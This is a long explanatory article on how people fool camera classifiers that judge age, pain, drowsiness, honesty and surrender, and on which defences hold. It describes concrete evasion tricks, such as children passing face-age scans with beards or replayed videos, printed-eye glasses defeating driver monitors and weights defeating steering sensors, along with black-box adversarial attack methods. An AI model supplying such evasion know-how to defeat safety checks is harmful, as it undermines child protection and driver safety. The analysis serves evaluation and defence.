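# How people deceive image classifiers that judge their state, and which defences hold

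## How a camera system judges a person's state, and how people deceive it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label or a number. The best-known ones name objects or match a face to an identity. Others judge a person's *state*, such as being under age, in pain, falling asleep at the wheel, physically in front of the camera, or trying to surrender. A camera can't record these states directly, so the software infers them from *cues*, the visible or measurable signs that usually accompany them. Skin texture and face shape are cues to age, a furrowed brow to pain, drooping eyelids to drowsiness, and raised hands to surrender. But people can change these cues without changing their state. They can frown when they aren't in pain or raise their hands without giving up, and a child can change how old she looks.

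Shops and online platforms use age estimates to decide whom to let in. Pain software scores facial expressions, chiefly for patients who cannot describe what they feel, and related products label emotions. In cars, a camera tracks the driver's eyelids and gaze and sets off an alarm. Banks and public agencies that verify people remotely run *liveness checks*, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. Recognising surrender is a legal requirement more than a product. The law of war protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or illness, and a weapon that picks its own human targets would have to recognise such people.

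### From camera to action

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. One way to comply is to ask users for a face scan. Suppose a 15-year-old holds up her phone to take one.

The lens bends the light, the sensor adds noise, and the phone adjusts the colours and compresses the file. The result is a grid of numbers. A detector searches the grid for a face and crops the image to it. If it finds no face, the process stops. A neural network then turns the crop into *features*, a list of numbers that summarise the patterns that helped to predict the label on the training photos. Nobody picks these patterns by hand, and they may differ from the ones a person would look at.

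From the features the network computes a score, here an age in years. Designs differ at this point. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, tested some models that return a probability for each age group, and took the probability-weighted average as the estimate. From general-purpose models that accept both pictures and text, they simply requested a whole number. They write the next step as a formula. If f(x) is the estimated age for image x and τ is the threshold, the decision is

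h(x) = 1 if f(x) ≥ τ, and 0 if f(x) < τ,

where 1 means old enough. They set τ at 13, a common minimum age on large platforms. The action comes last: the app opens the account, refuses, or asks for an identity document.

The system makes a *false positive* when it reports a state that the person is not in, and a *false negative* when it misses a state that the person is in. Age tests treat "old enough" as the positive answer, so a child judged to be an adult is a false positive and an adult judged to be a child is a false negative. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also counts failures to process, which are photos for which an algorithm returns no age.

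The operator's choice of threshold determines the balance between false acceptances and false rejections. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's ongoing test of age-estimation software, describes a policy that accepts anyone whose estimated age is at or above a "challenge age" and sends everyone else to a further check. On photos from immigration offices, with the challenge age at 25, the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 edition wrongly accepted between 1.9 and 52 per cent of 17-year-olds. At 28, the range fell to between 0.5 and 26 per cent, but a higher challenge age also means that more people who are old enough have to prove it. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in a later round of results, from May 2026, the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7 per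 cent, plus or minus one point.

Distance from the threshold also matters. At a challenge age of 25, one algorithm in the August 2025 edition accepted 2 per cent of 14-year-olds and 10 per cent of 17-year-olds. Someone who wants to deceive such a system only needs to push its age estimate above the challenge age, even if they don't look convincingly adult, and the older they are, the smaller the increase they need.

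### Posing, camouflage and spoofed signals

*Posing* means producing a cue with one's own face or body without being in the state it indicates, as when a patient who is not in pain grimaces. *Camouflage* means changing or covering one's appearance so that the system misses the person or a cue, as when a tired driver wears dark glasses. A *spoofed signal* is a cue that comes from something other than the person's real state, such as a photo of someone else's face in front of the lens.

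All three came up in *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026), a study based on focus groups with 15 Australians aged 12 to 16 in the first months of the ban. A 14-year-old boy said that he had passed Snapchat's face scan in the dark by looking serious and sucking in his cheeks. A 12-year-old girl said that someone had passed with a Santa beard. A 15-year-old described holding up a phone that played a video of another person's scan. These are the children's own accounts, and some are second-hand. Several participants also reported that no platform had checked them, or that a banned account came back within days, so a child who got through cannot be sure that the trick was the reason.

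Some deceptions fit more than one of the three kinds. A Santa beard is camouflage because it covers a smooth chin, but it also adds a sign of adulthood that the wearer lacks.

Which defence can work depends on where the judgement fails. Dark glasses hide the eyelids the software needs to measure, so it gets the cue wrong, and a different sensor might fix that. When someone feigns surrender, the software correctly detects the raised hands but wrongly infers the person's intention, and a sharper picture would not correct that error.

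Training can widen the gap. A model learns whatever features predict the label in its training data, including *shortcuts*, which can change without the person's state changing. Sarridis and colleagues give facial hair as an example. Unlike lipstick, it has a real link with adulthood, and relying on it improves accuracy as long as people don't draw on fake beards.

People deceive these systems to get credit for a state they aren't in or to hide one they are in. The motives below are examples.

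| State | Why fake it | Why hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Under age | An adult wants to enter a service meant for children | A child wants an account, or a drink |
| In pain | Medication, sick leave, compensation | An athlete wants to stay in the game |
| Drowsy or distracted | Rarely any reason | A driver wants the alarm to stay quiet |
| Physically present | A fraudster wants to pass as the account holder | Someone wants to walk past a camera unnoticed |
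| Surrendering | A fighter wants the enemy to hold fire | Rarely any reason |

Hiding a state and faking one are nearly the same act when the state is age, since a child who hides that she is a child is claiming to be an adult. The two are very different for surrender, where nearly all the danger of deception comes from faking. Research on face recognition has similar terms, *dodging* for escaping recognition and *impersonation* for passing as someone else, but these concern who a person is, so results from that field apply to judgements of state only by analogy.

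### What the attacker knows and can change

Whether a system resists deception depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A description of these is called a *threat model*. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) sorts attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and see the answers. Gray-box attackers fall somewhere between. Testers use white-box attacks to find the worst case, though black-box attacks are more practical.

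A teenager facing an age check is a black-box attacker who sees only a pass or a fail, not a score. Some attack algorithms can work from this alone, and the efficient ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. That is still far more attempts than one teenager would make in front of a camera. But the children Nansen and colleagues interviewed traded tips at school and picked up others from social media, so the relevant number of attempts may be the total for a whole peer group.

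Most of the technical literature concerns the *adversarial example*, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives the wrong answer, although the true label has not changed. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) starts its formal definition by treating an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. In the classic case, the adversarial example is another point so close to the original that a person notices no difference. The methods that made the subject famous date from 2013 and need white-box access. The attacker computes how the model's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, then shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that favours the wrong answer. That research conventionally keeps the changes small, but a change that deceives an age check does not have to be. A Santa beard changes thousands of pixels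 by a lot, and the result is still an adversarial example because the child wearing it is no older.

These attacks are either digital, changing pixel values, or physical, changing the scene in front of the camera. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) draws this distinction for robots and other machines that act on what their cameras record. Digital attacks assume that the attacker has access to the model's input, which *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes as difficult to get in the real world. Access is difficult with a camera on somebody else's wall, but much less so with a face scan on the user's own phone. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists one attack that intercepts the camera's data before the operating system handles it.

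A physical attack must still work after the camera has captured and processed it. In *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide one's identity from face recognition, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) list lens distortion, sensor noise, white balance and compression among the obstacles, and report that patterns designed without regard to them lose much of their effect. Physical attacks must also keep working as lighting, pose and distance change, which often makes them conspicuous, according to *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025).

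How well an attack works on a digital image is therefore a poor guide to how well it works on paper or skin. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) compared altered ballot images before and after printing and scanning, and found that the most effective digital attacks were not the most effective on paper. Printed patterns that stayed closest to the digital original did not fool the models more often either. Unlike faces, ballots are flat and do not move. For surveillance cameras, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) concludes that researchers should test the entire pipeline, over time and across sensors, instead of a single model. The same reasoning applies to a pipeline that ends in an age check or an alarm.

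People who deceive such systems for gain often don't use mathematical optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the American identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks and collect unemployment benefits, including some that used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. NIST describes this case and another from outside face analysis, in which researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. None of the 100 examples showed signs of computed optimisation, so a defence that stops only computed patterns would have missed them all.

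### How faking weakens a cue

Simple faking does its damage through arithmetic, and invented numbers show how. Take 1,000 people, of whom 200 are in some state, a prior probability of 20 per cent. The cue appears in 90 per cent of those 200, which makes 180 people, and in 5 per cent of the other 800, which makes 40. The software detects the cue without error. Of the 220 people who show it, 180 are in the state, so seeing the cue makes the state

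180 / (180 + 40) = 82 per cent

likely. If the system says yes whenever it detects the cue, it is right about 940 people in 1,000.

Now give the others a reason to fake. Of the 760 who are not in the state and do not show the cue, 40 per cent start producing it, and produce it well. That adds 304 people to the original 40. The cue now appears in 344 of the 800, or 43 per cent, and the same sighting makes the state only

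180 / (180 + 344) = 34 per cent

likely. The system is right about 636 people in 1,000, down from 940. The classifier has not changed, and it still detects every cue correctly. What changed is the population in front of it.

Faking does serious harm even when fewer than 40 per cent of those 760 people do it. Once about 18 per cent fake the cue, a person who shows it has only an even chance of being in the state. At about 89 per cent, the cue is equally common in both groups and carries no information. The rarer the state, the fewer fakers it takes to outnumber the genuine cases.

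Hiding a cue, by contrast, makes its absence less reliable as evidence. If 40 per cent of the 180 genuine cases in the honest population suppress the cue, seeing it is still fairly good evidence, since 73 per cent of the people who show it are in the state. But among people who do not show it, the share who are in the state rises from 2.6 to 10.8 per cent. A driver alarm depends on that second figure, because its silence is supposed to mean that the driver is awake.

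Published accuracy figures usually come from tests on people who aren't trying to deceive the system. Hanaoka and colleagues tested algorithms on about eleven million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices, where hardly anyone had a reason to look older for an age estimator. Their test excludes live sessions in which a person can try again, as well as disguises, cosmetics and other presentation attacks, which put a fake or altered subject in front of a genuine camera. The best algorithm accepted 1.9 per cent of 17-year-olds, who, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to fool it.

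## Posed expressions, faked pain and feigned attention

Researchers can study faked pain more cleanly than a faked age because they can cause a volunteer harmless pain, ask the same volunteer to fake it, and film both. A laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, published two such experiments, in 2009 and 2014, and in both its software told real pain from faked far better than people did. These experiments provide much of the evidence that software can detect posing on camera.

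### From muscle movements to a pain score

Expression software usually builds on the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks facial movements into *action units*, each corresponding roughly to one muscle or muscle group. Unit 4 lowers the brow, unit 6 raises the cheeks, unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips and unit 26 drops the jaw. A trained coder notes which units appear and grades the intensity of most of them from trace to maximum. Learning the system takes about 100 hours. Coding a recording takes roughly 100 times its length, according to *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (Prkachin and Hammal, 2021), so hospitals can't realistically do it by hand.

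They also summarise a review of 37 studies, which found that a few actions reliably separate people in pain from people who are not: a lowered brow, tightened muscles around the eyes, a wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, and an open mouth. A common pain score adds up most of these. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang (2026), in *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, describe it as a sum of four components, which in the usual notation is

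pain score = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43.

AU43 is eye closure and counts 0 or 1. The other units run from 0 to 5, so the highest possible score is 16. A patient in pain who lowers her brow slightly (1) and tightens the muscles around her eyes (3) scores 4. A man who is not in pain but scowls hard (4) and narrows his eyes just as much (3) scores 7. The score doesn't depend on whether a movement is voluntary, so overacting raises it.

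Software replaces the human coder with a set of classifiers. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain* (Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee, 2009) describes a program that finds the face in each video frame, aligns it by the eyes, nose and mouth, and scales it to 96 by 96 pixels. Filters then measure how strongly the image varies in 8 directions and at 9 levels of detail. From these measurements, 20 classifiers each produce a score for one action unit or brow combination. A higher score indicates greater confidence that the action is present, and the score also carries some information about how strong the movement is.

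Many such detectors were trained largely on acted faces. Actors and students can produce an expression on demand, facing the camera in good light, and the researcher knows the label in advance. Spontaneous expressions are weaker, come mixed with talking and head movements, and need hours of expert coding before they can be used for training. Littlewort and colleagues combined 2,500 posed examples with 3,000 from people interviewed about their strongly held political opinions.

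The detectors worked much better on posed faces than on spontaneous ones. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a random image with the facial action higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On people left out of training, the average was 0.93 for posed faces and 0.77 for spontaneous ones. For brow lowering, one of the main signs of pain, it fell from 0.98 to 0.73. Talking, lighting and head movement in the interviews caused some of the drop, so posing does not explain all of it.

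Acted examples can also teach a classifier the wrong cue. Vural and colleagues (2007) filmed tired people in a driving simulator and found that they yawned less often shortly before they fell asleep, whereas someone asked to act sleepy will probably yawn.

Even software that measured facial muscles perfectly would still have to infer a person's state from their expression. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs, Marsella, Martinez and Pollak, 2019), a long review of the psychological evidence on emotions, concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that how they express an emotion varies a great deal with culture, situation and individual. It also found that the same facial expression often accompanies several different states. People may scowl because they are angry, concentrating or smelling something bad. Software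 can therefore detect a scowl correctly and still be wrong to infer anger, even when nobody is pretending.

Expressions of pain also overlap with those of disgust. Kunz, Peter and colleagues (2013), in *Pain and Disgust*, applied heat to 60 participants and showed them disgusting pictures, and found nearly the same individual facial actions in both cases, but with different strengths and combinations. Knowing which muscles move is therefore not enough to tell pain from disgust, and the faked-pain experiments showed the same for telling real pain from posed pain.

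### The cold-water experiments

Littlewort and colleagues filmed 26 students, 20 women and 6 men, who each held a forearm in water for 60 seconds, three times. The first time, the water was at 20 °C and the students just sat there, to give a baseline. The second time, it was again at 20 °C, but they had to convince an expert that they were in pain. The third time, the water was at 3 °C, which caused real pain.

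The researchers then showed the clips to 170 undergraduates with no training in facial coding and asked whether each one was real or fake. The students were right 49.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

People exaggerated when faking pain. Their brow lowering was 2.7 standard deviations above their own baseline, 1.8 more than during real pain. An expert spent 60 hours coding about 15 seconds of each clip by hand and also found that brow lowering was the only action that separated the two conditions. But only nine of the 26 people lowered their brows significantly more when faking. The other 17 showed no significant difference, so brow lowering alone could not show whether they were faking.

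So the researchers trained a second classifier on the output of all 20 detectors over the full minute. They used *cross-validation*, training the classifier on 25 people, testing it on the remaining one, and repeating this until everyone had been left out once. This ensured that they never tested it on a face it had been trained on.

The first version cut each minute into six overlapping windows and described each window with 100 numbers, such as the median and range of each detector's output. It reached an area under the curve of 0.72. A later version measured how movements unfold. It found bursts of activity at eight time scales, added up the intensity within each burst, and counted the bursts of each size. When given one real and one faked clip, it told them apart correctly 88 per cent of the time.

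Bartlett, Littlewort and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic decoding of facial movements reveals deceptive pain expressions*, developed the idea further and trained some of the human observers. The 170 untrained observers told real pain from faked pain 51.9 per cent of the time. Another 35 practised on 24 pairs of clips, learning which clip in each pair was faked, and reached only about 55 per cent. The machine, which used the length of movements and of the pauses between them, reached 85 per cent.

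### What gave the fakers away

Mueller writes in *Computers See Through Faked Expressions of Pain Better Than People*, the university's announcement of the 2014 study, that the most useful single feature was how and when the mouth opened. Fakers opened their mouths too regularly and with too little variation, but no particular muscle gave them away.

A photo can't show how much the timing of a movement varies. In a made-up example, one person's mouth opens after gaps of 5, 6, 5 and 6 seconds, and another's after gaps of 2, 9, 4 and 7. Both average 5.5 seconds, and a still taken at any opening may look the same. They differ only in the spread of the gaps, and measuring that takes a video long enough to include several of them.

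The usual explanation is that the brain controls the face through two pathways. Deliberate movements start in the motor cortex, whereas spontaneous expressions are thought to start in deeper areas. Littlewort and colleagues describe spontaneous movements as smoother, more symmetrical and more reflex-like, and deliberate ones as less smooth, with more variable dynamics. This seems slightly at odds with the finding that fakers' movements were too regular, although jerky movements can still come at even intervals. The experiments didn't measure brain activity, so they can't confirm this explanation.

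*Temporal dynamics of pain smile* summarises research finding that genuine smiles tend to build and fade slowly around a short peak, while fake ones tend to appear and vanish quickly around a long peak. It then applies the same measurements to real, simulated and suppressed pain. In *The Timing of Facial Motion in Posed and Spontaneous Smiles* (2004), Cohn and Schmidt correctly classified 93 per cent of smiles from the size and timing of the initial movement. Dibeklioğlu, Salah and Gevers (2012) classified about 87 per cent correctly in a much larger set of 1,240 smiles from 400 people. The people who posed smiles for that set knew they were smiling for a camera and lost nothing if the smile looked false.

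People may notice more than the 49 to 55 per cent suggests. In *Unveiling the Truth in Pain*, Zanelli, Lui and colleagues (2025) asked 24 women how intense each expression was and how much pain the person really felt, but not who was lying. The women rated faked expressions as more intense and genuine ones as more painful. When asked directly who is lying, people may rely too much on a lowered brow, which they expect in a face in pain and which fakers exaggerate. However, the researchers had kept only the clips on which three earlier raters agreed best, which may have made the task easier than judging ordinary faces.

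### What the accuracy figures leave out

Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang's 2026 review still lists the results of 88 against 49 per cent and 85 against 55 per cent side by side, but the first result compares two different tasks. The machine scored 88 per cent when it was given a real and a faked clip and had to tell which was which, while the students scored 49 per cent judging one clip at a time, which is harder. If the scores for real and faked clips follow bell curves of equal width, 88 per cent on pairs corresponds to about 80 per cent on single clips. The machine would still be well ahead, but an insurer never has a matching clip of the claimant that is known to show real pain.

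The sample was also small. If each of the 26 people supplied one pair, 88 per cent is 23 correct answers, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 96 per cent. That range is probably too high, because the researchers tried several kinds of classifier and two sets of features on the same people. Although cross-validation stops a classifier from memorising a face, researchers can still settle on the method that happens to suit their sample.

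Another weakness is that everyone faked pain in the second minute and felt real pain in the third, so anything else that changed during the session, such as boredom or getting used to the camera, could have helped the classifier tell the two apart. Littlewort and colleagues had filmed a second group in the reverse order but kept that footage for a later paper, because imitating a pain you have just felt is a different task from imagining one.

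Faking pain after feeling it is closer to real life, since somebody who exaggerates a back injury has usually had a sore back. In *Analyzing facial action units in children to differentiate genuine and fake pain* (Alkhouli, Al-Nerabieah and Dashash, 2023), 300 Syrian children aged six to nine imitated their own reaction to a dental injection after having one. But the children had no claim to win, and the San Diego students also had little at stake. The students got one minute, no practice and no sign of whether they had fooled the detector. A claimant with money at stake could rehearse in front of a mirror, or with the same software if it were on sale.

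It is also unclear whether the results carry over to patients. Prkachin and Hammal (2021) point out in *Automated Assessment of Pain* that researchers have developed pain software on a handful of databases, all from Western industrial societies, and that laboratory pain lacks the anxiety, depression and worry about its meaning that come with an illness. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang add that most pain studies trained and tested their models on parts of the same dataset. In *Decoding Fake Pain*, published by the International Association for the Study of Pain, the neuroscientist Katja Wiech worries about patients who show real pain in an unusual way. A classifier that has learned typical expressions of pain may wrongly label theirs as fake.

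The number of such patients depends on how common faking is. If 100 of 1,000 claimants were faking, a detector that correctly classified 85 per cent of each group would flag 85 fakers and 135 people who were in pain. This means 61 per cent of the people it flagged would be telling the truth.

Faked pain is not a pressing problem for much of today's pain software, because its users have no reason to pretend. PainChek, a commercial app, mainly serves people with dementia who can't report their pain. But *Towards Intelligent Pain Monitoring Systems* (Naseer, Tayyib and Rashid, 2026) lists checking patients' own reports among the benefits of automatic pain recognition. Such checks matter most when someone doubts the patient, and in those cases the patient may have something to gain by pretending.

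### A limit on every detector

A detector's true positive rate is the share of posed cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of genuine cases it flags by mistake. However good the software, the first rate minus the second cannot exceed the *total variation distance* between genuine and posed inputs, a measure of how different the two groups are.

The proof is short. A detector amounts to a set A of inputs that it flags. If P(A) is the share of posed inputs that fall in A and G(A) the share of genuine ones, then

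true positive rate − false positive rate = P(A) − G(A) ≤ TV(P, G),

because the total variation distance, TV, is defined as the largest difference that any set at all can achieve. A detector that sometimes flips a coin does no better, since its result is an average over several such sets and an average can't exceed the maximum.

In an invented example, the camera records only how strongly people lower their brows. The table gives the number of people out of 100 in each group.

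| Brow lowering | Genuine pain | Unpractised fakers | Practised fakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Moderate | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Strong | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two columns. For unpractised fakers, it is (30 + 0 + 30) / 2 = 30 percentage points. The best detector flags everyone with strong brow lowering, which catches 50 of 100 fakers but wrongly flags 20 of 100 genuine patients. For practised fakers, the distance is only 10 points, and the same rule catches 30 of 100 while still wrongly flagging 20 of 100 genuine patients.

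If an insurer will tolerate only 5 false accusations per 100 genuine patients, the best it can do is flag a random quarter of the strong cases. This catches 12.5 of the unpractised fakers and 7.5 of the practised ones. No amount of training data can improve on this, because the people themselves have become more alike.

The limit was not yet a problem in the San Diego laboratory. If half the clips are fake, accuracy equals one half plus half the difference between the rates at which the classifier labels fake and genuine clips as fake, so 85 per cent accuracy means a difference of 70 points. Sampling error aside, the untrained fakers' expressions differed from genuine ones by at least that much. Nobody has measured how much of the difference would remain after a week of practice with feedback. If fakers can't control the timing of their expressions, practice won't remove all of it. The two-route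 explanation gives some reason to expect this, but the experiments didn't test it.

The distance also depends on what the system records. A longer video or an extra signal, such as a pulse, can increase the distance but not reduce it, provided the detector uses the extra information well. If the system judges only a gesture that anyone can perform perfectly, the distance is close to zero. For example, a fighter who feigns surrender can raise his hands exactly as a sincere one does.

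### Drivers who look attentive

Drivers have the feedback that the students lacked. The alarm sounds or it doesn't, and they can try again on every trip.

Camera systems estimate drowsiness mainly from the driver's eyelids. A standard measure, PERCLOS, is the share of time, often over a minute, that the lids cover at least 80 per cent of the pupil. To detect distraction, the software estimates where the head and eyes point and how long they stay away from the road. Many systems use infrared light so that they work at night and through some sunglasses. The European Union has required a distraction warning in every new car since July 2026.

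Some driver-assistance systems long relied on a cruder cue, the slight force that a hand exerts on the steering wheel. In April 2021 the American testing organisation Consumer Reports showed on a closed track that a Tesla would steer itself with nobody in the driver's seat if a weight supplied that force. About a month later Tesla began using the camera above the mirror to monitor drivers. At the end of 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update that strengthened the warnings. In April 2024 the country's road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough.

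The magazine Car and Driver reported in 2021 that joke glasses with open eyes printed on them deceived General Motors' Super Cruise, which tracks the driver's eyes in infrared. The American Automobile Association compared camera monitoring with steering sensors in 2022 and found that cameras kept drivers more engaged and were harder to cheat, though its testers could get round both kinds. Software that checks whether the eyes blink and follow the road could reject printed eyes, but not a driver who keeps her eyes forward while thinking about something else.

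The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by car insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated driving systems in March 2024. It called one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor, and none met all its requirements for monitoring the driver.

Later that year it published a study of what happens when drivers live with such a system. Fourteen people drove a Tesla for a month each and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention over some 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They soon learned the sequence of warnings. On average they responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel, and the warnings escalated less often after the first week. These drivers weren't necessarily trying to deceive anybody, but a nudge stopped the warning and let them go back to what they were doing. The system measured steering force, not faces, but drivers would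 learn the same habit from a camera alarm that stops after one glance at the road.

### Students who look honest

Remote exam software, or *proctoring* software, watches students through their webcams. It flags a recording when the student looks away too often, turns their head or leaves the picture, or when a second face or voice appears. A teacher or a paid reviewer is then supposed to look at the flagged parts. The software is meant to judge honesty, and gaze is an even weaker cue to honesty than to attention. Students look away to think, and they can cheat without looking away if the help appears on the exam screen.

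Bergmans, Bouali, Luttikhuis and Rensink tested one widely used product in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021). Thirty computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands took an exam while the software monitored them. The researchers told six to cheat and five to act nervously but stay honest. The software flagged none of the six cheaters, and a human who independently checked the recordings caught one.

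The researchers put the software's sensitivity very close to zero, but six cheaters are too few to show that. A system that catches 39 per cent of cheaters would still miss all six about one time in twenty. These students also knew more about computers than most. Still, unlike the pain studies, the experiment included people who had thought about how to beat the system, and the software did no better than the human reviewer at catching them.

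Most of the students still thought the software would deter cheating, and the researchers compared it to a placebo. That deterrence depends on students not finding out how little the camera catches, but students talk to each other after exams, much like the teenagers who swapped tips about face scans.

In May 2021 ProctorU, a large proctoring company, announced that it would stop selling software-only proctoring and that trained people would review the sessions. Its own research had found that schools looked at only about 11 per cent of the recordings that the software had marked as suspicious.

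## Feigned surrender and injury in front of automated weapons

The programs that told real pain from faked pain had a minute of close-up video, but a drone films people from above and at a distance. Its software would have to judge surrender or injury from raised hands, a rifle on the ground or a body lying still, and anyone can produce those cues at will.

The US Department of Defense defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It is uncertain whether any army has used one against soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tested drones around mid-2024 that killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar with no human oversight.

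### What the law protects and what it forbids

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat. This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat, so an attacker who fails to notice a surrender may still break the rule.

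Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by *perfidy*. A fighter commits perfidy by leading the enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection or obliges them to give it, while intending to betray that confidence. Standard examples are feigning surrender, feigning incapacity from wounds, and misusing the signs of the United Nations or a neutral state. Camouflage, decoys and other ordinary tricks of war remain legal. The United States and Israel, which have not joined the protocol, dispute which harms the ban covers.

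Posing is not a crime in itself. A soldier who plays dead until enemy troops have passed and then crawls home has deceived the enemy, but he hasn't used the deception to kill, injure or capture anyone. A classifier that detected every pose still would not identify which posers intended to shoot.

### From a gesture to an intention

Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that recognising surrender is much harder for an autonomous weapon than recognising a target. He grants that a machine may learn to pick out enemy soldiers, for instance by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But to detect a surrender, it must also establish what the soldiers are doing, such as whether they have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands.

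This part of the argument is the most dated. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2015, and software that tracks a person's limbs in video is now common. Smoke, darkness and awkward camera angles still cause errors, which better sensors can reduce.

Better sensors help less with context, because forces signal surrender in different ways. A tank crew that wants to surrender typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and climbs out. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while its crew comes on deck. Ships use flags and lights, and fighter aircraft have no widely agreed signal. Infantry conventions differ between countries and units, so the two sides may not share them. Since no fixed list of gestures covers all these cases, Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising an intention.

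Sparrow identifies three intentions in surrender. The person intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, intends the enemy to notice this, and intends to make it so clear that an enemy who failed to notice would be negligent. A soldier who throws away his rifle and hides in a cellar intends only to stop fighting, so he has not surrendered. Sparrow includes the third intention because surrender works a little like a promise, in that giving the signal sincerely changes the person's status, and the enemy may no longer lawfully shoot him.

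A soldier who feigns surrender, like one who sincerely surrenders, wants the enemy to notice his signal and recognise it unmistakably. He lacks only the intention to stop fighting, which is the intention a camera is least likely to detect. If he performs the gesture well, the total variation limit means that a classifier cannot tell him from a sincere soldier by the gesture alone.

Soldiers sometimes have other evidence, and they may lawfully fire on people who seem to be surrendering if they can reasonably conclude that the surrender is false. A weapon that could never recognise a false surrender would be easy to exploit repeatedly. Members of a unit could raise their hands whenever it approached, then start fighting again once it left. Perhaps nobody would ever find out unless the weapon recorded or transmitted what happened.

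Programming the weapon to remember feigned surrenders would not fully solve the problem. Sparrow thinks a machine might well recognise perfidy if a unit raises its hands, the weapon breaks off its attack, and the unit immediately opens fire. But when the same unit raises its hands again, the machine would need to be very confident that the earlier signal was a deliberate deception and that the new one is too. The unit might really be surrendering this time, perhaps because it has run out of ammunition.

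Most such weapons also could not take prisoners. Sparrow suggests that if no troops are near enough to take charge of soldiers who have surrendered to a machine, the soldiers would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Their side would see this as lawful, but the enemy might see it as proof that the surrender was false. He warns that armies could come to suspect every surrender to a machine, which he calls disastrous.

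Feigned injury raises a simpler problem. An unconscious soldier is protected without intending or signalling anything, so a weapon has to infer his condition from posture, movement and perhaps body heat, but a soldier waiting in ambush also lies still.

### How reliable such a weapon would have to be

People also fire on soldiers who are trying to surrender, by mistake or because they don't bother to check. Sparrow describes three standards that a machine might have to meet. The *empirical standard* is what human soldiers achieve in the field. The *reasonable expectation standard* is what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort to check. Under the standard of *perfection*, the machine must almost never attack anyone who has surrendered.

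The choice of standard matters because a weapon can meet one and fail the other. Suppose soldiers in the field fire on 10 of every 100 people who surrender to them, and careful soldiers would fire on 3. A weapon that fires on 5 would meet the empirical standard and save lives compared with the soldiers it replaced. It would fail the reasonable expectation standard, because people who surrendered to it would be more likely to be fired on than if they had surrendered to a careful soldier.

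Sparrow argues that someone who judges the rules of war by their consequences should accept the empirical standard, because a weapon that meets it makes war less deadly. Someone who thinks surrendered soldiers have a right to protection should demand at least the reasonable expectation standard. The case for perfection is that we forgive soldiers for some mistakes because of human limits, which machines may not share. Sparrow doesn't choose between the standards. In 2015 he expected that even the lowest would take some time to reach. He gives no figure for how often soldiers fail, and without one nobody can tell whether a machine has reached that standard.

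### Ways around the problem

Sparrow examines four proposals for weapons that would not need to recognise surrender, and finds that each either leaves part of the problem unsolved or gives up much of what makes the weapon useful.

One defence is to require a person to approve every attack. Requiring approval only when the weapon detects a possible surrender wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't request approval when it missed one. But a weapon that needed approval for every attack couldn't attack when the enemy jammed its radio link or when events moved too fast for a human decision, and armies want autonomy largely for those situations.

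*Restricted targets.* Engineers could limit the weapon to attacking other uncrewed machines, but there would then be little reason to build it. They could limit it to soldiers who are firing, since they have plainly not surrendered, but enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever it came near, and this tactic would not be perfidy. The weapon could also aim at guns instead of people, or use non-lethal ammunition, but a shot that disables a cannon can kill its crew, and rubber bullets sometimes kill.

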